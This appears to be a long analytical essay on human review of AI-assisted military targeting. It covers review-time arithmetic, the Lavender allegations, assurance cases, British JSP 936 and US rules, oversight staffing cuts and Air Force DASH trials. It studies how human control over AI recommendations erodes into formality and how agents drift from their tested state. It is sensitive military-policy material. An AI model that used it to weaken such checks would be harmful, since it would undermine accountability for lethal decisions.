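We can't tell from these numbers how long anyone spent on a target. Central Command surely had more than four reviewers, and its planners had probably studied many of the first day's targets before the war. But if reviewers rejected any nominations, they examined more targets than they approved. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike order. He quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The Pentagon could largely settle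 the question by publishing the median review time and the share of nominations that reviewers rejected.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and a check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

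If the 90 per cent accuracy rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that each target is male would reveal the mistakes that involved women, but almost no others. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 working hours at 20 seconds per person, or 9,250 hours at 15 minutes per person.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The military stated its rules but gave no review times, so it didn't directly answer the officer's account. The West Point researchers doubt the early reports of approvals within seconds. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions that outsiders without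 privileged access can hardly establish what part such software played in a particular strike. The 20-second figure is therefore a serious allegation about some officers' practice and hasn't been established as an average.

### What a reviewer can check in seconds, minutes and hours

The times below are rough estimates for a headquarters whose software displays its records well.

| Time | Check | What makes it possible |
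|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The date and source of each piece of data | Good records |
| Seconds | Whether the location is on a no-strike list | Good, up-to-date records |
| Seconds | How often the model errs in these conditions | Test records |
| Seconds | Which conditions or inputs produced the output | An interpretable model |
| Minutes | Whether a second sensor confirms the object | An independent sensor |
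| Minutes | Whether the stated reasons are true | Good records |
| Minutes | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones | An interpretable model |
| Hours | Who is in or near the target, and what a strike would do to them | Surveillance, analysts and a lawyer |
| Hours | Whether another plan would be better | Staff officers |

Only two of the nine checks need an interpretable model. For most of the others, the programme must keep each item's source and date attached to the nomination and show them on the screen. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* already sets a similar requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whose technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A ministry could write the same clause into a contract for decision-support software.

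The quick checks remove some false nominations but miss others. Suppose that 20 of the 99 false nominations in the example come from old data, 10 are on the no-strike list and 69 are harmless trucks that look like launchers. A reviewer who spends one minute on each nomination can remove the first two groups. That leaves 95 true and 69 false nominations, so 42 per cent of the list is still wrong. If a second sensor then confirms 95 per cent of the real targets and 5 per cent of the harmless trucks, about 90 true and 3 false nominations remain, and less than 4 per cent of the list is wrong.

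If the second check takes ten minutes, the whole procedure takes about 31 of the 48 available hours and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. With 1,000 nominations in the same proportions, it would take about 158 hours, so the headquarters would need 14 reviewers instead of four and enough drones to look at about 845 objects. If such a headquarters fails to check its nominations, it is short of people and sensors, which a readable model would not supply.

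The no-strike list can also be wrong. American intelligence maps reportedly failed to show that a former military building in Minab, Iran, had become a school. A reviewer who checks a target against an outdated list will approve it in good faith, whatever kind of model nominated it.

Stated reasons need more care. Suppose a language model recommends striking a depot, and its stated reason is that two convoys unloaded ammunition there last night. A reviewer can look for the convoys in the drone footage. If the footage shows them, the commander has a good reason to regard the depot as a military target, even if the model reached its recommendation in some other way. The reviewer still can't tell what the model left out, such as a report that refugees are sleeping next door.

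A readable rule would show that omission at once. With an opaque model, the reviewer can add the report about the refugees, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. That may take only seconds, but language models sometimes change their advice when someone rewords the question, so one rerun is weak evidence.

Other checks will always take longer. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets correctly. The manual warns that careless target development can, in extreme cases, damage the United States and its allies strategically. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), armed forces are now using AI in judgements about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. A reviewer can check the casualty estimate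 against data on who lives nearby, but has to decide personally whether it is excessive.

### Radar and human experts

Defenders of opaque models reply that commanders have always relied on things they can't inspect. A watch officer doesn't examine a radar's signal processing before believing that an aircraft is 40 kilometres away, and a general can't directly observe how an intelligence chief reasons. If the third premise ruled out every source whose workings the commander can't see, it would rule out most of the people and equipment a headquarters relies on.

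This disproves the simplest version of the argument, but radar has advantages that many AI models lack. Engineers understand the physics and can predict how rain, hills or jamming will affect its readings. Radar also has a narrow task. It can show where an aircraft is and how fast it is moving, but not whether its pilot intends to attack.

The setting also matters. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) states that the learned software developers now propose to use in cities and ground operations does not behave in reliably predictable ways outside its training conditions. The comparison with radar therefore supports using an opaque detector that performs a narrow task in conditions where testers have measured its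 performance, but it gives little support to using a model that ranks 1,000 buildings by their importance to the enemy.

Human experts are closer to such a model because they answer broad questions and, as psychologists have found since the 1970s, often misreport the causes of their own judgements. An intelligence chief's explanation may be no more faithful than a language model's, but the chief has a known history, can refuse to guess and may lose a career over careless advice.

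A commander also rarely depends on one expert. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the defence analyst Bryan Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. He says an AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to understand how it decides. This is a stronger argument than claiming that human reasoning is transparent. If a headquarters replaces 20 planners with one model and one reviewer, it loses most of the people who might have objected. It could keep several planners to work alongside the model and check the plan, but it would save less labour.

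### When a measured record is enough

A good record is a real ground for trust, and a reviewer can read it in seconds. How much it justifies depends on what happens if the commander waits. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is right, *L* the harm if the commander ignores a right one, and *W* the harm if the commander acts on a wrong one. Acting does less expected harm than ignoring the warning if

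*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *L* ÷ *W* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

Suppose a ship with 200 sailors receives a missile warning, but the object might be an airliner carrying 290 people. If the missile would kill everyone on the ship, *L* ÷ *W* is 200 ÷ 290, or 0.69. When 95 per cent of such warnings are right, the threshold is 0.05, well below 0.69, so the captain should fire if there is no time for anything else. When only 49 per cent are right, the threshold rises to 1.04 and the captain should hold fire. The captain can work this out without knowing how the model works.

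The calculation is unreliable if *p* was measured under conditions unlike the current ones. A record from an exercise full of missiles would greatly overstate *p* on a quiet day near a civilian air route. The calculation also leaves out a third option. If 30 seconds remain, the captain can call the aircraft by radio, which may be better than either firing or ignoring the warning.

A system's track record is a weaker reason to accept its recommendation for a planned strike. If a headquarters approves 1,000 target nominations only because 95 per cent are usually right, it should expect about 50 wrong strikes, and the duty to verify applies to each target. For a campaign plan, there is usually no track record.

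### Approving limits in advance

A commander can also examine the grounds for a recommendation before time is short. On Monday, a general might approve a rule for the next 48 hours. Under the rule, the software may recommend return fire only against artillery that two radars have located within the past minute, and only inside a marked area that civilians have left. On Wednesday, an officer with 90 seconds to respond only has to confirm that these conditions still hold. The general had two days to question the rule, and a lawyer could read it even if the software that locates the guns is opaque.

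This is a strong reply as long as the facts don't change. But families may return on Tuesday night to collect their belongings, so someone must watch the area and have the authority to suspend the rule. The general could also set limits so broad that they permit almost anything, which would make the advance approval itself a formality.

Recent American doctrine may move part of the process in this direction. The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's June report on the revision. Under the existing procedures, a person starts each action, whereas the new text describes possible systems in which AI would start some steps under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed several years of work and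 drew on lessons from past operations.

*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, concludes that commanders will no longer approve each strike in advance but will monitor the system and veto strikes. The phrase it quotes from the doctrine, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", doesn't establish that, because the action could be as harmless as requesting another satellite image. Until the Pentagon publishes the text, outsiders can't tell which actions the phrase covers. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

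The difference between approval and monitoring matters most when reviewers run out of time. Four reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each nomination can get through 192 in a day. If 1,000 arrive, the other 808 wait if each needs approval, but go ahead unreviewed under monitoring, which lets each nomination proceed unless someone stops it. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. Requiring approval by default preserves that distinction even when reviewers can't keep up. Monitoring is much easier to defend for steps that a commander can reverse, such as moving a drone.

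### Time pressure that commanders choose

The enemy only sometimes sets "the time available," though the third premise implies that it always does. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in September 2026 that American formations must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems" and tracked in real time, according to *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026). A unit under such an attack can't wait an hour for a second opinion.

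But an attacker often sets its own pace. American commanders chose the day the Iran campaign began. If four reviewers had spent the previous 30 days on a list of 1,000 fixed targets, they would have had 86 minutes for each instead of less than 3. On the morning of the attack, they would have needed only to check for new information, such as a change in a building's use.

Software can also add to the time pressure. Klare reports that after a strike the combined Maven and Claude system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool meant to work even faster. If a headquarters doesn't add reviewers when its software speeds up, it has chosen to give each target less attention. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the question is how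 fast a military chooses to "run with scissors", or can risk not doing so.

Military leaders have serious reasons to want speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the United States has "to stay ahead" in AI, including in targeting cycles, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). An attack on many air defence sites at once can protect the aircraft that follow, and a mobile launcher that survives the first hour may fire in the next. Fast strikes can also stop an enemy from rebuilding its forces, and if speed shortens a war, it may save civilians too.

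These reasons apply to targets that can move or shoot back, and much less to a factory, a bridge or an office. The ICRC notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", which means slowing down to get a better look, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. A headquarters could therefore run two queues. Reviewers would handle mobile launchers within minutes, under limits a commander had already approved, while fixed targets would wait for the full set of checks. If the 342 daily strikes in Iran had included 100 urgent ones that took 5 minutes each to review, four reviewers would have had almost 10 minutes for each of the others. Seven reviewers would have had about 19.

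Some safeguards take very little time. Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert to hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and to require a one-sentence reason for each approval. If each reason takes 20 seconds to write, reasons for 1,000 nominations would take less than 6 of the 48 available hours. A reviewer could still enter the same reason every time, so someone would have to read a sample. Talbert also wants the analyst who finds a target and the commander who authorises the attack to be different people, which restores one of the separate human judgements that the software merged.

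### Where the argument holds

The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that grounds can come only from the model's reasoning and that a shortage of time cannot be relieved. But a second sensor, a dated record or a tested error rate can provide better evidence than an explanation, and a headquarters could often add reviewers or delay the strike. The first two premises hold despite the objections if grounds include evidence from outside the model.

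The argument therefore fails for an opaque model that flags vehicles that a drone can then examine. It also fails for a missile detector with a well-measured record in similar conditions, when waiting would lead to deaths. It is weak for fixed targets, because reviewers can usually study them before the attack.

The case against opaque models holds when the harm is irreversible and reviewers have neither independent evidence nor a relevant record. A language model's warning that an enemy general will attack within the hour is one example, if the staff can't trace it to reports they can check. A single merged probability of nuclear attack is another. Claims about who a person is can also qualify, since a second camera can confirm that someone is a man with a telephone but not that he commands a rocket unit. An interpretable model would help in these cases by showing which reports or phone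 contacts led to its conclusion, but only if reviewers had time to investigate them. With 20 seconds for each name, reviewers could read the model's reasons but not check whether they were true.

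## Assembling the evidence and obtaining approval

Once a programme has tested its model, users and procedures, it has many separate results. The official who approves the system usually took no part in the tests and may have only an hour to read about them. In an assurance case, the programme explains to that official what the evidence is meant to establish and why it is enough. Writing the case also exposes the main difficulty with an opaque model, which is giving a reason to believe that it will behave in the field as it did in the trials.

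### A short assurance case for target nominations

An assurance case starts with a top claim, breaks it into supporting claims and attaches evidence to each. The definition in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also requires the argument to be auditable and its assumptions to be explicit. The argument is often drawn as a tree, with different symbols for claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

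For the nomination system in the earlier examples, the top claim might be that it is acceptable for nominating missile launchers to a brigade commander in daylight, over dry terrain, using imagery from a named sensor, and where 50 to 200 of every 10,000 objects are launchers.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The limits suit the decision: at most 5% of nominations wrong and 10% of launchers missed | Hazard analysis, legal advice, analysts' own error rates |
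| 2. The model met both limits in trials | 12,500 harmless objects without a false alarm, 29 launchers without a miss |
| 3. The trials resembled the conditions of use | Dates, places and sensors of the test images, compared with recent images from the unit's area |
| 4. The system stops nominating outside those conditions | Trials in snow, at night and with a different sensor |
| 5. Reviewers catch enough of the remaining errors | A trial with planted errors, using wartime crews and time limits |
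| 6. The unit will run the version that was tested | Version records, and a contract that forbids unannounced changes |

Writing the claims before running the tests helps a programme see what evidence it needs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the American defence department, puts a preparation phase before the phases that establish and then maintain assurance. A programme that drafts claim 4 early will notice that it needs pictures of snow, but if it waits until after the trials, it will be tempted to leave the claim out.

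Small doubts about each claim also add up. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the six claims and the doubts are unrelated, the assessor should be only about 74 per cent sure that all six are true (0.95^6). To be 95 per cent sure of the whole case, the assessor would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each claim.

### The gap an opaque model leaves

Opacity makes little difference to claims 1, 5 and 6, or to claim 2, which only requires counting. It mostly causes trouble for claim 3, because two sets of images can resemble each other in every way testers thought to compare and still differ in a way that affects the model's output.

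Suppose the network recognises a launcher partly by the long shadow of its tube. The testers matched the terrain, weather and sensor, but took all their pictures in the morning. At noon the shadows shrink and the network starts to miss launchers. The testers hadn't listed time of day as a condition because nobody knew that the network used shadows. If the model had been a readable rule, a reviewer would have seen shadow length among its inputs and asked for pictures taken at noon.

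Claim 4 has a related weakness. A network trained without examples of snow may still label a snow-covered truck with high confidence, so its confidence score is a poor guide to whether the input is unlike its training data. Ordinary software that reads a weather report and switches off nominations is easier to defend, but it works only for conditions that somebody anticipated.

The programme can narrow the gap by restricting the top claim to the hours and districts in the test set, and by having the approval expire after 60 days or when anyone retrains the model. The commander then couldn't use the system in the afternoon, because the test set doesn't cover those hours.

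The gap is wider for AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and may remember earlier sessions. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. They argue that agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that has a month of stored notes is no longer quite the same system that was tested, even if no one has updated it.

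Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak part of such a case is the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Well-run tests may still fail to support a well-worded claim. The researchers think narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission or a measured amount of variation between runs, could be supported if test methods mature. Where no evidence can be obtained, they would assign the remaining uncertainty to a named owner and attach an expiry condition to the approval. That seems right to me only if the owner has the authority to withdraw the system, which an expiry condition alone does not provide.

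Nobody can write claim 2 for a campaign plan from a language model, so a programme can't go on to claim 3. At most, it could honestly claim that the model's drafts are right in the parts that staff can check, and that planners compare them with their own drafts.

### Cases that nobody challenges

An assurance case can look complete and be wrong. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, a kind of assurance case, had been finished about a year and a half earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and over 30 per cent "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

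Powell and Oswald (2024) likewise warn that assurance of AI for national security can easily become rubber-stamping if the organisation buying the system doesn't scrutinise the case hard enough. Even diligent reviewers may reach different verdicts. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about industrial machinery, found that objective criteria for accepting a case were a problem, although ideally every auditor would reach the same result.

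The same workshops discussed letting a supplier protect its intellectual property by hiding the internal details of its part of the case. The ministry might then read that the nomination system's training images were representative without seeing any of them. The supplier would be concealing the evidence as well as the model. A ministry that accepts this arrangement should at least have its own cleared inspectors examine what is hidden.

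### Why aviation certification does not fit a learned model

Aviation has the most demanding tradition of approving software. Under its main standard, DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and an assessor can trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. For example, a requirement that a display warn of aircraft within 10 kilometres leads to a more detailed requirement to compare the measured range with 10 kilometres. A few lines of code implement that comparison, and a test checks them. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised.

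An assessor learns little about a neural network from either method. If the requirement is to find launchers, none of the network's millions of parameters carries out that requirement or any identifiable part of it. Measuring coverage also reveals little, because the network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and a single test image will typically run nearly all of it.

The British Ministry of Defence acknowledges that traceability is often lost at the level of detailed requirements. For behaviour that a model learns, teams must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. Much of the argument then depends on the data rather than the code. If the training set has no launchers under netting, an assessor can see that no training data supports the requirement to find them.

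Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is meant to turn this approach into an agreed process. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from Britain's military air safety regulator, still listed it as under development that October. The working groups chose to begin with models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze. This scope suits an image detector much better than a language model.

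Until such a standard applies, the Military Aviation Authority, founded after the Nimrod review, recommends keeping models fixed once trained, using them only within a defined operating envelope, and surrounding them with safety monitors built by traditional methods. In a targeting system, a monitor could be a few lines of conventional code that delete any nomination more than ten minutes old. The Authority's notice is meant for systems that affect the flight or safety of aircraft, and for air traffic control, where the Authority expects virtual "co-controllers" to help detect conflicts between flights. It would mostly not cover targeting software in a ground headquarters.

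The regulator takes a stricter view of testing than the ministry's general directive. It considers testing a complex system in all foreseeable conditions infeasible, and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". The directive, as described earlier, relies on test performance when a system's decisions cannot be explained. I find the regulator more persuasive where an error could kill, because no number of trials held in the morning would reveal the shadow problem described above.

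### The British directive, step by step

The directive is JSP 936, the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Its scope explicitly includes AI that develops courses of action, so it covers decision support. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one.

The team must assess ethical risk at the start and again after any material change. Each use gets a risk rating, from minor to critical, that determines who approves it. The organisation running the project can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Major ones go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

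The rating reflects the residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards are in place and work as intended. For a nomination system whose main safeguard is human review, that risk depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 95 per cent of 99 false nominations a day, about 5 get through, but if they catch 40 per cent, about 59 do. A team that assumes the first rate could obtain a junior official's approval for a system that performs at the second, so the rating should be based on claim 5 and its trial.

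Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Its executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance to a senior civil servant. When developers hand a system over to a user, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that every component organisation has nominated an officer. A separate mechanism for independent ethics assurance, which would give the officer a second opinion, is recommended but not required, and only for large or risky projects.

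The two principles most relevant to opaque models are both compulsory. Systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and systems "must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The detailed rules under these principles are uneven.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Work out how much each group that deals with the system needs to understand | Design models to be interpretable, with explanations and measures of uncertainty |
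| Reliability | Set performance targets and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk | State how each requirement will be demonstrated |
| Test data | Keep training, test and verification data separate | Collect verification data separately where possible |
| Verification and validation | Test across the operating envelope and at its edges, and show safe behaviour outside it | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient |
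| Suppliers | Prove competence, and document the origin of all training and test data | Consider access to data, algorithms and models in the contract |
| Use | Monitor performance at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check output that supports risky decisions |

A programme could do everything in the middle column with a model that nobody can interpret. The right-hand column contains most of what would let an outsider inspect the model or judge whether the tests were thorough.

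The supplier rule is the hardest to meet with a language model. Documenting the origin of every text in a training set drawn largely from the internet is close to impossible, and a defence company that builds on another firm's model may never have seen that set. Such a company must offer "compelling arguments" that the third-party software hasn't undermined confidence in the product. A team that can't comply may tailor the rules, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. The Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon has summarised for suppliers, offers teams a more practical format in model cards and system cards. These short documents record what a model is for and how it performed.

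**Assurance.** The last chapter requires assurance in proportion to the harm that wrong output could cause. It also contains the directive's clearest ground for refusing an opaque model. Imprecise requirements, lost traceability and unpredictable behaviour make the assurance process less certain, and where that presents too much risk, "AI must not be adopted". The directive doesn't set a threshold for that risk.

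In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, human interaction with AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They regard the directive as a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisations able to apply it. They based their findings on a structured reading of the requirements, which can show where teams are likely to get stuck but not how often they do.

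The ministry largely agrees. In its cover note, it calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. Some of the missing guidance has since appeared, including an ethical risk assessment toolkit listed under *Supporting Resources* on a military ethics website. Contracts are further behind. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* observes that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and that the duty to monitor performance has not yet been translated into concrete contract terms.

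### American rules for advice and for weapons

The United States has no single equivalent of the British directive. A programme manager has to work out which of several rules apply, and the rule with the most demanding approval requirements covers only weapons.

| Rule | Does it reach software that only advises? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | No |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, all AI that national security agencies adopt |
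| The Pentagon's AI test manual | Yes, except generative AI and reinforcement learning |
| Fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, section 1533 | Yes, AI models that the department uses |
| Accreditation by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Only models that analyse imagery and other geospatial data |

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials review most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice, before development and again before fielding. A drone that picks one target by itself can need their approval, while software that nominates 1,000 targets a day for human approval does not need it under this directive. This difference makes sense if reviewers properly check each target, but it is hard to defend if they have only seconds to do so. The update that NSPM-11 ordered may change the review requirements, so a programme manager should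 check which version of the directive is in force.

CSIS has proposed treating targeting software as a weapon system. That would presumably bring it under the legal review that the Pentagon requires for new weapons, and make it harder to treat as ordinary office software. But Maven changes constantly and much of it is routine record-keeping, so a full weapons review of each update would leave soldiers with old software. The proposal would work better if it applied only to the functions that nominate or rank targets, so that a new model for nominating targets would trigger a review but a change to the interface would not.

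The rules that do cover advice are more general. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to set up a cross-functional team and to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing its AI models. Such a framework would let one headquarters reuse another's evidence, though only for similar conditions. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the department's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting program. It found that the rules explicitly cover AI testing only when combined with supplementary guidance, because the core testing guidance omits some AI-specific material. A hurried team could follow the core guidance and never characterise its system's operating envelope.

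Accreditation is the closest thing to a certificate for a single model. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, to evaluate such models against a standard framework. Accreditation could supply much of the evidence for claims 2 and 3 in the example, but not for claim 5, since an accredited detector may still go to a headquarters whose reviewers approve everything. The agency was running Maven's image recognition when the pilot began, so the accreditors needed to be independent of colleagues whose models they might judge.

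### Certification in NATO, India and China

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023 and hoped to finish it that year. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence still described it as being in development. A shared certificate would be useful to an alliance in which one country's software may nominate targets for another's forces. But British forces could not rely on it alone, because British policy requires their own senior officer to be satisfied that any foreign AI they use meets that policy.

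India's armed forces received a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. It sets out principles, including reliability and transparency, and guidelines for evaluating systems against them. China presented principles for military AI in a position paper to a United Nations weapons conference in 2021. An outsider can't learn from principles of that kind who examines a Chinese command system, or what evidence would lead the examiners to reject it.

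### Who is left to do the checking

All these procedures need people who can read the evidence and object to it. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, examined two Pentagon offices that are supposed to do this.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapon programmes. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to eliminate functions that the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126 instead of 89, perhaps because it counts posts differently, but also reports the reduction to 30.

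The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. There were about 3 programmes per post before the cuts and nearly 4 in January 2026. If the list had not shrunk, there would have been almost 6. Some of the apparent recovery therefore comes from the office overseeing fewer programmes.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the officers who assess individual programmes said they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. For an opaque model, the loss of expertise may matter more than the workload. An assessor who has never tested a neural network is unlikely to ask whether 6,000 video frames show 6,000 different trucks or the same 60 trucks many times.

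The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for the department's ethical principles on AI. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI in the same month. The comparison is a little unfair, because the armed services and agencies do most of the work themselves, but the central office is supposed to give them guidance and tools. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the audit, says the office is unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganises.

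The council through which the services share their problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had run into difficulties in those months that collaboration would have helped with. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing.

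The auditors also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten hand-picked projects can't represent all 378, but they show that a project can begin without the requirements that an assurance case would have to start from.

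Bot Mutiny reports that, in one answer, the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. More staff would not solve that, because an assessor with no contractual right to see the training data can only repeat what the supplier says about it. The department can obtain that right most cheaply before it signs the contract.

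## Deciding whether to field before testing is complete

A headquarters often wants new software before testing is complete. The programme can make it wait, or field the system and finish the tests later. Waiting prevents the errors that further testing would expose, but the headquarters meanwhile keeps using its old methods, which also cause delays and mistakes.

### The American case for speed

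The Department of War (2026) prioritized speed in its AI strategy, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He grouped test and evaluation with policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. The Pentagon's AI test manual is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive it.

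Hegseth also wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The goal is the same whether a model summarises maintenance records or helps choose targets.

NSPM-11, which followed in June, called for frontier models "without delay". Its published text sets no one-month deadline, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute one to it. The White House also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that this plan assumes speed and safety can advance in parallel. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, is sympathetic to that approach but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

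The argument for speed is strongest during a war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). If he is right, the military would have lost some of those aircraft had it spent another year testing the tool. Delay can also do harm in peacetime. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that the Pentagon's shrinking workforce could end up with too few people to keep using the old methods and without the AI tools that new methods require.

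Faster work is not necessarily a benefit, though. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) cites an official who said computer vision raised the number of targets processed each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler finds that this speed and scale did not bring strategic success in Iran.

### What the Air Force measured

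The most detailed public figures on AI planning come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025. In each round, software teams built tools for one step of battle management, and the Air Force compared the results with those of military staff working without them.

| Round | Task | Staff alone | With AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible actions | Baseline | Twice as many problems handled | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors at about the human rate |
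| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors at about the human rate |
| DASH 3 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of human plans usable, 97% for the best tool |

The DASH 2 times imply that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). The two figures may cover different parts of the task.

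Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be faulty, and an officer would need five hours to check all 300 at one minute each. The tools ranked their options, so the soundness of the top few matters most, and an overall validity rate doesn't measure that.

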